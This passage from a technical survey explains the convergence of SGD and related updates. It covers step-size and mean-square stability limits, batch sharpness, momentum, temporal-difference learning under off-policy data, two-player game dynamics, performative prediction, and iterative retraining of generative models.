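Shrinking the step size during training can bring the error below the noise floor. In the example, a step size of 1/k at step k makes x the average of the examples drawn so far, and this average has variance 1/k. In general, the step sizes must tend to zero so that the noise's effect vanishes, but their sum must be infinite, or training could stall before it reaches a minimum.

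The schedule 1/k works badly if the curvature is much lower than expected. With a curvature of 0.1 instead of 1, about 24% of the initial error would remain after a million steps. *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains* (2023) notes that decaying the step size more slowly while averaging the parameters over the run gives better results in theory and in practice.

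Averaging also helps when the step size stays constant. On a quadratic loss, the stationary distribution is centered on the minimum, so the average of all iterates converges to it. In the example, the average after 10,000 steps has a random error of about 0.01, whatever the step size. Starting the run at 10 adds a systematic error of 0.008 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.08 for 0.01. This error is smaller for the larger step size because the effect of the starting point decays faster.

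On other losses, the average is slightly off the minimum. If the loss curves more on one side of the minimum, the iterates spend more time on the flatter side. For the loss eˣ − x with gradient noise of ±1, the average settles about 0.03 below the minimum at η = 0.1, and about twice as far below at η = 0.2. Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that this shift is proportional to η to first order. Running SGD with step sizes η and 2η, then subtracting the second average from twice the first, therefore cancels most of the shift.

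For non-convex losses, the guarantees are weaker. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, study deep networks without nonlinear activations, trained with squared error and a strong enough penalty on large weights. They prove that with suitable shrinking step sizes, the weights under SGD stay bounded with probability one and approach the set of points with zero gradient. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out over longer stretches, and the run follows gradient flow more closely. The points it approaches need not be minima, and the case without the penalty remains open.

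### One loss, four limits

So far the noise has not depended on x. If a model can fit every example exactly, this kind of noise vanishes at the minimum, but each batch still has its own curvature. Suppose there is one parameter, and its minimum is at 0 for every example. Nine examples in ten have curvature 1, and the tenth has curvature 31. The average curvature is 4, so the full-batch step size limit is 0.5.

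With one example per step, a step size of 0.2 multiplies the error by 0.8 nine times in ten and by −5.2 otherwise. The mean error shrinks to a fifth at each step. The mean squared error is multiplied by

0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 5.2² = 3.28.

Yet a run converges to 0 with probability one. The average logarithm of the factor's size is 0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 5.2 = −0.036, so in the long run the error shrinks by about 3.5% per step.

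These facts are compatible because very unlikely runs dominate the mean square. A typical stretch of ten steps contains one steep example and multiplies the error by about −0.70. Ten steep examples in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, but they multiply the squared error by 2 × 10¹⁴, so they alone add about 21,000 to the mean square.

The step-size limit therefore depends on which kind of convergence one means.

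| Limit on η | What holds below it |
|---|---|
| 0.065 | every possible step reduces the error |
| 0.082 | the mean squared error goes to 0 |
| 0.5 | the mean error goes to 0 |
| 1.65 | a run converges to 0 with probability one |

The proof by Dieuleveut and colleagues uses the first of these limits, since their L has to cover the steepest example. The last need not be a single threshold. If the rare curvature is 51 instead of 31, runs converge with probability one at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.3 but diverge at 0.1.

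For neural networks, the mean-square limit is usually the better guide, because a rare excursion from which SGD would eventually recover on a quadratic loss can move a network's weights to a region where the quadratic approximation no longer applies. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, point out that a theory of stability in probability allows SGD to converge with step sizes far above the full-batch limit, but that extensive experiments by two other groups never showed this.

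### Heavy tails

Now suppose that the examples also disagree slightly about where the minimum lies, so each step adds a little noise. The run no longer converges to 0, and the occasional factor of −5.2 amplifies whatever error is present. The resulting stationary distribution has heavy tails: the probability that |x| exceeds a large number t falls only as a power, t^(−κ). For a random curvature h, the exponent κ solves

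E|1 − ηh|^κ = 1,

where E stands for the average over examples. In the example, κ is about 11.5 for a step size of 0.07, 2.6 for 0.08 and 0.56 for 0.1. It equals 2 exactly at the mean-square limit of 0.082, and from there on the variance is infinite. Below 0.065 no step can increase an existing error, so there are no heavy tails.

The variation in curvature causes these heavy tails, even if the added noise is small and bounded. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) shows that in linear regression they would not arise if every step multiplied the error by the same factor. According to *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), they are unavoidable in linear regression when the inputs can take any value, because there is then always some example steep enough to make a step overshoot.

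Larger batches make the tails lighter because they average the curvature over more examples. For a model with one parameter and average curvature a, *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) estimates the tail exponent for batch size B as B(2/(ηa) − 1). The variance becomes infinite when this exponent falls to 2, which happens at ηa = 2B/(B + 2). That is a third of the full-batch limit for single examples and 94% of it for batches of 32.

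All of this depends on the gradient growing in proportion to the distance from the minimum. If the slope levels off, as on the earlier loss that continues as a straight line, a distant parameter moves back in steps of limited length and cannot keep getting further away.

### The exact mean-square limit

Mulayoff and Michaeli derived the mean-square limit for any number of parameters. Assume that the model fits every example exactly, and let Hᵢ be the Hessian of example i at the minimum and H their average. For batches of B out of n examples, define

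p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)),

which is 1 for single examples, 0 for the full batch and roughly 1/B in between. With one parameter, average curvature a and variance v of the curvature across examples, the limit is

η = 2/(a + pv/a).

In the example, a is 4 and v is 81, so the limit is 0.082 for single examples. In a large dataset, batches of 10 raise the limit to 0.33, and batches of 46 bring it within 10% of the full-batch limit.

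With many parameters, one has to follow the covariance matrix Σ of the error, which describes its average size in every direction. One step changes it to

Σ′ = Σ − η(HΣ + ΣH) + η²[(1 − p)HΣH + p · average of HᵢΣHᵢ].

Chao Ma and Lexing Ying had reduced the stability question to a maximization over all possible covariance matrices, which is hard to solve. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that the worst direction of this linear map always corresponds to a covariance matrix, so the maximization can drop that constraint and an ordinary eigenvalue gives the step-size limit. This limit has the familiar form of 2 divided by a generalized sharpness.

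SGD with batch size B has the same mean-square limit as a method that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise. Larger batches therefore never lower the limit. Since p is about 1/B, Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that moderate batches behave almost like full batches.

That conclusion depends on how similar the examples are. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has its own feature, so its loss curves only in that feature's direction. With batches of 32, the formula then gives a step-size limit about 31 times lower than the full-batch limit. Their bound accounts for this by requiring larger batches when the Hᵢ vary more.

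In their experiments, small ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits ended with a sharpness close to 2/η for batches of 32 or more, and well below 2/η for smaller batches. For batches of one and two, a lower bound on the generalized sharpness matched 2/η over a wide range of step sizes. This confirms the formula, but it doesn't show that networks usually train at this limit, because the researchers chose large initial weights and a warm-up to push the runs to it.

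If the model cannot fit every example, the same limit applies, and the noise floor rises steeply as the step size approaches it. In the example with single-example batches and added gradient noise of variance 1, the variance of the error is 0.33 at η = 0.08 and 0.0097 at η = 0.04. Cutting the step size late in training lowers the noise floor, which helps explain why the loss often drops suddenly at that point.

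### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for the quantity that plays the role of sharpness when networks train with small batches. Let g be the gradient of a random batch's loss and H_B the Hessian of that same loss. They define batch sharpness as

(average of gᵀH_B g) / (average of ‖g‖²),

where both averages run over all possible batches. It measures how strongly a batch's loss curves in the direction in which that batch moves the parameters. To second order, a step changes the loss on its own batch by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀH_B g. On average, the two terms cancel exactly when batch sharpness is 2/η.

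The experiments used fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error, mostly on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10. Batch sharpness rose early in training and then hovered around 2/η for a wide range of step sizes and batch sizes. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, and that level was lower for smaller batches.

A measurement can plateau at 2/η even when curvature does not limit training. In the opening example with η = 0.1, the squared batch gradient averages 1.0526 at the noise floor and the squared full gradient averages 0.0526. Their ratio is exactly 2/η = 20, even though the curvature is only 1 and the run is far from its stability limit. Andreyev and Beneventano found that a similar ratio stays near 2/η during most of training simply because SGD always jitters.

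They therefore changed the settings mid-run. When they increased the step size or reduced the batch size after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the loss spiked, and batch sharpness then settled near the limit for the new settings. The ordinary sharpness was below 2/η before and after these changes, so judging by that measure, one would have expected no spike. Changing the batch size is an especially clean test because it does not immediately change the full-batch loss, and therefore does not immediately change the ordinary sharpness. When they instead reduced the step size or increased the batch size, batch sharpness started to rise again.

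The theory behind batch sharpness is less settled. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that the mean squared batch gradient grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin proportional to η. The two-curvature example suggests that the theorem needs further conditions. Its batch sharpness is (0.9 × 1³ + 0.1 × 31³)/97, about 30.7, which exceeds 2/η for step sizes above 0.065. But the mean squared error and the mean squared gradient still shrink for step sizes up to 0.082. The theorem's margin doesn't explain this, because rescaling the example makes the margin negligible. At η = 0.07, a step raises the loss on its own batch on average, but the next step usually uses a different batch.

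The two 2026 papers discussed below use a different definition. They compute gᵀH_B g/‖g‖² for each batch and average these ratios. In the two-curvature example, this gives 4 instead of 30.7, so their measurements may not agree with those from 2024.

### Why the ordinary sharpness stays below 2/η

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives a formula for the gap by adding noise to the two-variable cycle that describes full-batch self-stabilization. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the sharpness minus 2/η. As before, α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. With gradient noise ζ of variance σ² in the steepest direction,

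x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ.

As with full batches, the sharpness stays level on average only if the mean of x² is 2α/β. But each step now adds η²σ² to the mean square, so the factor 1 + ηy has to be slightly below 1 to compensate. If x² and y are uncorrelated, the balance is

2α/β = (1 + ηy)² · 2α/β + η²σ²,

and for small y this gives

gap = −y ≈ ηβσ²/(4α).

For the earlier loss ½sx² − 0.02s with a step size of 1, where α = 0.02 and β = 1, the formula gives an average curvature of about 1.88 instead of 2 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise keeps the oscillation going, so sustaining it takes less curvature.

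Since σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, the gap should be too. The paper tests this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which makes 2/η = 200. A small tanh network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The effect was much larger in a convolutional network, which settled at 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. For the tanh network, the gap fell as B^(−1.27) and the measured noise variance as B^(−1.21). Exponents somewhat steeper than −1 are expected, because the noise variance falls faster than 1/B when batches are drawn without repetition from a small dataset.

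Other results fit less well. The formula contains a factor η, but the measured gap shrank as η grew, from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. The paper attributes this to α and β also changing with the step size, which is plausible but leaves the dependence on η untested. The absolute size of the gap is also untested, because the theory needs the value of α on a smoother reference path, and α was often negative where the paper measured it. At a batch size of 100, batch sharpness was about 183 and the ordinary sharpness about 200, so the ordinary sharpness was closer to 2/η in that run. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness peaked at around 95 and then collapsed, whatever the batch size.

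The formula also conflicts with the experiments of Andreyev and Beneventano, who found no power law in the batch size that held across their networks. Under SGD, the sharpness settled well below 2/η, but it did not when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, even noise with the same covariance as SGD's. Noise that randomly reweighted the examples, and so changed the Hessian along with the gradient, did reproduce the effect. The formula depends only on the variance of the gradient noise, so it should apply to both kinds. It may be missing the effect of variation in curvature, which alone produces a gap of pv/a in the mean-square limit of Mulayoff and Michaeli. Gradient noise and variation in curvature may well both lower the sharpness, in proportions that depend on the network, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

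### Momentum with small batches

With full batches, heavy-ball momentum raises the limit on the sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η, where β is now the fraction of the previous step that the method repeats. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that small batches reverse this effect. In its experiments, batch sharpness settled near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At β = 0.9, these levels differ by a factor of 19. Nesterov's method settled near the same lower level with small batches and approached its own full-batch limit with large ones.

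Momentum carries the random part of each batch gradient into later steps, which multiplies its total effect by 1/(1 − β), so the noise acts as if the step size were η/(1 − β). Momentum damps gradients that change sign at every step, but the noise doesn't alternate in this way.

For one parameter, the exact mean-square limit combines both effects:

1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + pv/(2a(1 − β)).

The first term is the full-batch limit with momentum, and the second comes from the variation in curvature. The table gives the formula's values for the two-curvature example, assuming a large dataset.

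| Batch size | Limit without momentum | Limit with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Full batch | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Momentum lowers the limit for batches of fewer than about 96 examples and raises it for larger ones. The change was also gradual in the neural networks. On 8,000 images, the small-batch level held for batch sizes up to about 16, and much of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two levels.

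Andreyev and colleagues again changed a setting mid-training, this time raising the momentum β from 0.9 to 0.95 with batches of 16. The loss spiked, and batch sharpness then settled at a lower level. Small-batch runs with momentum and step size η also reached about the same ordinary sharpness as runs without momentum whose step size was η/(1 − β), although the parameters followed different paths. This supports lowering η when raising β in noisy training, so that η/(1 − β) stays the same. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 would mean halving the step size.

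The proof covers only the mean-square limit near a minimum that fits every example, and only when noise dominates and the step size is small. No one has yet proved that batch sharpness itself determines stability under momentum. The experiments used image classifiers no larger than ResNet-18, trained with squared error, so it remains unknown whether Adam or large language models follow the same pattern.

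## Do the arguments work when the update does not descend a fixed loss?

Banach's theorem applies to any contractive update map, whether or not the update follows the gradient of a loss. Contraction arguments can therefore be used for reinforcement learning, training with two opposing players, and models that influence their own training data. But a small step size may no longer be enough for convergence. In reinforcement learning with an approximate value function, convergence also depends on how often each state appears in the data. In two-player training, plain gradient steps can spiral outwards at every step size, although a method that uses the gradient from one step ahead converges. When a model influences its own training data, repeated retraining converges if the influence is weak enough, but not necessarily to the best model.

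### Values as a fixed point

Reinforcement learning trains an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A state's value equals its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the state that follows. The correct value function V is therefore a fixed point of the Bellman operator,

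(TV)(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s)V(s′),

where r(s) is the expected reward in state s, P(s′|s) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all s′.

Suppose two guesses at the value function differ by at most d in every state. Their averages over the next state also differ by at most d, so applying T leaves the guesses at most γd apart. T is therefore a contraction with factor γ in the maximum norm, which measures the largest difference in any state. Q-learning, which estimates the values of the best policy, uses a version of T that takes the maximum over actions in each state. This version contracts by the same factor, because the maximum of several numbers changes by no more than the number that changes most.

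For a single state with reward 1 that leads back to itself, γ = 0.5 gives T(V) = 0.5V + 1, the map from the opening section. With γ = 0.99, applying T 688 times is enough to cut the largest error to a thousandth of its initial value.

### Why data from the policy itself preserve the contraction

Most problems have too many states to store a value for each. A linear approximation describes each state s by a list of features φ(s) and estimates its value as φ(s)·w, where the weights w are the parameters. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives the reward R, temporal-difference learning, or TD, makes the update

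w′ = w + η(R + γφ(s′)·w − φ(s)·w)φ(s).

The TD update is a gradient step on the squared difference between the estimate φ(s)·w and the target R + γφ(s′)·w, except that it treats the target as a constant even though the target also depends on w. TD therefore does not, in general, descend a fixed loss.

The features usually cannot represent TV exactly. On average, TD moves the estimate towards ΠTV, where Π projects a function onto the closest one the features can represent. A projection can increase the largest error, so ΠT may not be a contraction in the maximum norm even when T is.

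Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, found a norm that works for both operators. Let π(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s in the long run, and define

‖V‖² = Σ π(s)V(s)².

Averaging over the next state cannot increase the norm, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the next state has distribution π if the current one does. T is therefore a contraction with factor γ. If the data come from the policy itself, Π maps each function to the closest representable one in the same norm, which by Pythagoras' theorem cannot increase distances. ΠT is then also a contraction with factor γ, so it has a unique fixed point v*, given by unique weights w* if no feature is redundant.

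This also shows that TD moves in the right direction. If g(w) is its average update direction, then

⟨w − w*, g(w)⟩ ≤ −(1 − γ)‖v_w − v*‖²,

where v_w is the value function with weights w. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use this inequality to prove convergence with probability one, for step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

The fixed point v* is generally not the best approximation to V, which is ΠV. Pythagoras' theorem gives

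‖V − v*‖² = ‖V − ΠV‖² + ‖ΠV − v*‖².

Since V = TV and v* = ΠTv*, the last distance is at most γ‖V − v*‖. Rearranging yields

‖V − v*‖ ≤ ‖V − ΠV‖/√(1 − γ²).

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's main theorem has the larger factor 1/(1 − γ), and they credit V. Papavassiliou with the improvement in a footnote. For γ = 0.99, the larger factor is 100 and the improved one is 7.1. If the features can represent V exactly, both bounds are zero and TD finds V.

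The update contracts more strongly when its targets include several actual rewards before using an estimate. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), averaging over targets of all lengths, with weights multiplied by c for each extra step, gives the contraction factor γ(1 − c)/(1 − cγ). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this is 0.908, and the error bound's factor falls from 7.1 to 2.4. Longer targets are noisier, however.

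### How other data can break it

Off-policy learning evaluates a policy using data whose state frequencies differ from that policy's own, for example because a different policy collected the data. In one example chain, state 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 leads back to itself with probability 0.9, and otherwise the episode ends. All rewards are zero, so the correct values are zero. The approximation has a single weight w, and the features of states 1 and 2 are 1 and 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w.

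If TD updates only state 1, each update gives

w′ = w + η(2γw − w) = (1 + η(2γ − 1))w.

For γ above 0.5, this factor exceeds 1 at every positive step size, as it does for gradient descent on a loss with negative curvature. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, w grows tenfold about every 25 updates.

The Bellman operator is still a contraction here, but the projection now expands distances. The projection gives weight only to state 1, so it fits its target exactly by changing w to 2γw. This also changes the value of state 2 to 4γw, and there are no data from state 2 to correct it.

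Updates of state 2 can offset the growth in w caused by updates of state 1. With γ = 0.99, an update of state 1 raises w by 0.98ηw, and an average update of state 2 lowers it by 0.436ηw. For small η, the weight therefore shrinks on average if state 2 is updated more than about 2.25 times as often as state 1. An agent that follows the policy visits state 2 ten times per episode on average, so TD converges. TD diverges if both states are updated equally often.

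*TD Convergence* (2023) attributes this divergence to the features, because the state that supplies the target has a larger feature than the state being updated. For any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a chain and features for which TD diverges.

Off-policy data are nevertheless useful, since they let an agent reuse old experience and learn about policies better than the one it is following. Several methods restore convergence:

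- The algorithms GTD2 and TDC remain stable with off-policy data and converge to the fixed point of ΠT, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. They minimize a true loss, the squared distance between v_w and ΠTv_w. When only state 1 counts, this distance is 0.98|w|, so half its square is a parabola with positive curvature.
- *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) replaces the projection with averaging operators, which estimate each value as a weighted average of others. Averaging can't increase the largest difference, so the contraction in the maximum norm survives. It also rules out the example above, because 2w is not an average of values no larger than w.
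- *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a stable form of Q-learning with linear features. It computes targets from an older copy of the weights, called a target network, and truncates the estimates. To get within ε of the solution, apart from an error due to the features, it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Ordinary off-policy TD can also converge when the Markov chains involved are reversible, meaning that each transition is as frequent in the long run as its reverse. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves this when the policy being evaluated and the one collecting the data both produce reversible chains with the same structure, and γ satisfies a further condition.

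### Neural networks as value functions

With nonlinear approximations, learning may diverge even on data from the policy itself. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example with three states and one parameter, in which the representable value functions form a spiral. The Bellman operator moves each function closer to zero but also rotates it, so the nearest point on the spiral is farther from zero than the original function. They call the example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether neural networks can behave this way.

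van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested this on 57 Atari games. The triad in the title consists of function approximation, off-policy data and targets that contain the model's own estimates. They trained 336 variants of a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, three times on each game. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so larger estimates reveal instability.

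Under standard Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above 100. Some estimates rose above a million, but they typically fell back below 100 later, and none grew without bound. Target networks and longer targets made such episodes much rarer. Larger networks made them more common, although the researchers had expected a more flexible network to behave more like a table with one entry per state.

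Target networks do not always prevent divergence. In the two-state example with updates of state 1 only, training against a fixed copy of the weight moves w to 2γ times the copy, so w still almost doubles with each refresh when γ = 0.99. A second learnable parameter does help in this example. When van Hasselt and colleagues changed the values to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), updated both states equally often and trained u as well, the estimates first grew and then converged to zero. The Atari runs show the same pattern, but the cause may be different.

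### Rotation in two-player training

Some methods train two models against each other. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. In the simplest such game, one player chooses x to minimize xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. If both take a gradient step at the same time,

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

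Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the equilibrium at (0, 0) by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 the factor is only 1.005, but after 200 steps the distance has grown 2.7-fold. Because the update is linear, the distance between any two runs grows by the same factor at each step, so no step size makes the update a contraction.

For a single loss, the Jacobian of the gradient is the Hessian, which is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that in a game each player contributes the gradient of a different objective, so the Jacobian need not be symmetric. For the game xy, the combined gradient is (y, −x), and its Jacobian has eigenvalues i and −i. This Jacobian rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so each step is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium.

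For an eigenvalue λ = a + bi, one gradient step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, and

|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + b²).

This is below 1 exactly when

0 < η < 2a/(a² + b²).

The limit is the familiar 2/a when b = 0, and no step size works when a = 0. The overall limit is the smallest of these limits over all eigenvalues.

Adding curvature to the game lets gradient steps converge. With the objective 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², the eigenvalues are 0.1 + i and 0.1 − i, and the step-size limit is 0.198. Without the xy term, the limit would be 20, so the rotation it causes reduces the limit about a hundredfold.

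This extends to nonlinear games. Suppose the combined gradient v changes by at most L times the distance moved and satisfies

⟨v(p) − v(q), p − q⟩ ≥ μ‖p − q‖²

for any two points p and q. Expanding the squared distance after one step gives a factor of at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L², so the update is a contraction for step sizes below 2μ/L². For a single loss the limit was 2/L, which is larger by the condition number κ = L/μ. In the worst case, the number of steps is proportional to κ² instead of κ. For κ = 1,000, a thousandfold reduction of the error takes about 14 million steps, roughly 4,000 times as many as for gradient descent on a single loss.

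### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point:

p̃ = p − ηv(p) and p′ = p − ηv(p̃).

In the game xy with η = 0.5, a plain gradient step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.5), which is 1.118 from the equilibrium. Extragradient uses (1, 0.5) only as a trial point. It then steps from (1, 0) using the gradient at the trial point, which also reduces x, and ends at (0.75, 0.5), 0.901 from the equilibrium.

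*A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) gives the Jacobian of this update at an equilibrium as I − ηA(I − ηA), where A is the Jacobian of v. Each eigenvalue λ of A therefore gives the update's Jacobian an eigenvalue 1 − z + z², where z = ηλ. For λ = i, the squared magnitude of this eigenvalue is 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for all step sizes η between 0 and 1.

More generally, 1 − z + z² has absolute value below 1 whenever z is nonzero, has a nonnegative real part and lies inside the unit circle. Extragradient therefore converges near an equilibrium if every eigenvalue λ is nonzero with a nonnegative real part and η is below 1/max |λ|. For a positive real eigenvalue, this limit on η is half the one for plain gradient descent. Looking ahead doesn't help with a negative real eigenvalue, such as the one in the off-policy example, because −z and z² are then both positive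 and the factor exceeds 1.

In alternating training, common in adversarial networks, the second player computes its step from the first player's new position. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that this keeps the iterates bounded on games with objectives like xy, but they circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) proves that simultaneous steps on such games still diverge even if both players use the same momentum.

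Optimistic gradient steps avoid the second gradient computation by reusing the previous gradient. They subtract 2ηv(pₖ) and add ηv(pₖ₋₁). *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) derives their exact step-size limit, which is 1/√3 for the game xy. The table compares the methods on this game.

| Method | Step sizes that converge | Long-run factor per step at η = 0.5 |
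|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | none | 1.118 |
| Alternating gradient steps | none | 1 |
| Extragradient | below 1 | 0.901 |
| Optimistic gradient steps | below 0.577 | 0.707 |

Extragradient can be faster if the trial step and the actual step have different lengths, which *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) allows. On xy, a trial step of 2 followed by an actual step of 0.4 multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.447, whereas the best factor with equal step sizes is 0.866. These lengths suit only this strength of interaction, and in a game with several strengths, the strongest limits both steps.

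### Models that influence their own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ). Retraining then finds the parameters with the lowest loss on these data, and the cycle repeats.

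Suppose that changing θ by some distance shifts the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. The shift is measured in Wasserstein distance of order 1, which averages the gap between paired draws instead of taking its root mean square. Suppose also that the loss is μ-strongly convex in the parameters, and that its gradient changes by at most L times any change in the parameters or the data.

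If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of their retraining losses differ by at most Lεd at any parameter setting. If the losses have curvature of at least μ, that gradient change moves the minimum by at most Lεd/μ. Retraining is therefore a contraction with factor εL/μ if ε is below μ/L. Perdomo and colleagues call the fixed point performatively stable, since retraining that model on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

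For example, let the loss be ½θ² − zθ, and let deploying θ produce data z with mean 1 + 0.25θ. Then μ = L = 1 and ε = 0.25. Retraining gives

θ′ = 1 + 0.25θ,

which goes from 0 through 1, 1.25 and 1.3125 to 4/3. But the average loss that a deployed model actually incurs is

½θ² − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = ¼θ² − θ,

which is lowest at θ = 2. The loss is −0.89 at the stable point and −1 at the best one. Retraining stops at 4/3 because no other parameter does better on the data that 4/3 produces. It ignores the fact that a larger θ would also produce data on which the loss is lower.

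The stable point can even be the worst choice. If the mean of z is 0.75θ, retraining gives θ′ = 0.75θ and converges to 0. The average loss of a deployed model is then −¼θ², which is highest at 0. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Kε/μ of every best point, where K bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful only when feedback is weak or curvature is strong.

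Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. Take the loss zθ with θ restricted to values between −1 and 1, and let z equal 0.01 times the current θ. If θ is positive, so is z, and fully minimizing the loss on that round's data moves θ to −1. The next round moves it to 1, and θ alternates between the two forever. Taking a single gradient step each round avoids these jumps, because θ′ = (1 − 0.01η)θ converges to 0 for moderate η.

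The rule for nonlinear games also covers gradient steps under strongly convex losses when the data depend on θ. Let v(θ) be the average gradient on the data that θ produces. This dependence reduces the constant μ in the condition on v to μ − εL and raises L to at most (1 + ε)L, so a small enough step size gives a contraction for every ε below μ/L. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence under a stricter condition on ε, with step sizes up to 2/(L + μ).

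Later work loosens other assumptions. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies several agents that retrain at once and affect one another's data. In practice, each retraining also has some error because it uses a finite sample. If retraining contracts by a factor q and each round adds an error of at most e, the models eventually stay within e/(1 − q) of the equilibrium. In the example with q = 0.25, a model with errors of at most 0.03 per round eventually stays within 0.04 of 4/3.

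*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining can converge under stronger feedback when it also uses data from earlier rounds. Suppose the mean of z in the example is 1 − 1.1θ. Ordinary retraining overshoots the fixed point, 0.476, by 10% more each round, but retraining on equal parts of the last two rounds' data converges to it.

### Generative models trained on their own outputs

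Generative models can also change their own training data, because the text and images they produce end up on the web, where developers collect data for the next models. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analyze a model that retrains on its original real data plus m synthetic examples per real one. They assume that training maximizes the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the data.

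With unlimited samples, the best fit to the real data, θ*, is a fixed point. If the current model is slightly off, real data pull the next model towards θ*, and synthetic data pull it back towards the current one. When the model can reproduce the real distribution exactly, both kinds of data pull equally hard per example, so each round multiplies the error by m/(1 + m), the synthetic share of the training data. This is below 1 for every finite m. For example, if the model estimates a mean whose real value is 2, and half of its data are synthetic, the update is again θ′ = 0.5θ + 1.

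An imperfect model makes the two pulls differ. Bertrand and colleagues measure this by r = Lε/α. Here ε is the Wasserstein distance between the best model's outputs and the real data, L is the rate at which the Hessian of the log-likelihood changes from one example to another, and α is the smallest curvature of the average log-likelihood at θ*. They prove convergence from nearby starting points if

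m(1 + r) < ½.

This condition never allows more than a third of the data to be synthetic. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, improved the contraction factor to

m(1 + r)/(1 + m(1 − r)),

which is below 1 if r < 1 and m < 1/(2r). For r = 0.1, the permitted synthetic share rises from 31% to 83%. As r approaches zero, the new condition allows any share below 100%.

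Bertrand and colleagues also retrained image models repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model remained stable with equal numbers of synthetic and real images, a ratio that falls outside their original condition but is compatible with the improved one. On a face dataset, the same type of model was stable only when m was below about 0.5. Every model deteriorated when trained only on its own outputs.

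In that case the contraction factor is 1, so sampling errors no longer fade. Suppose each model is a normal distribution fitted to 100 samples from the previous one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but repeated multiplication typically shrinks the variance slowly, as with the random curvatures in the earlier SGD example. The standard deviation typically halves in about 140 rounds and eventually goes to zero. This loss of variety is one form of model collapse.

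### Selection, other models and fresh data

People often publish only the best of several generated images, and this selection moves the fixed point. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a model trains only on its selected outputs, its average reward, a measure of people's preferences, rises to the highest level available at the start, and the variation in reward disappears.

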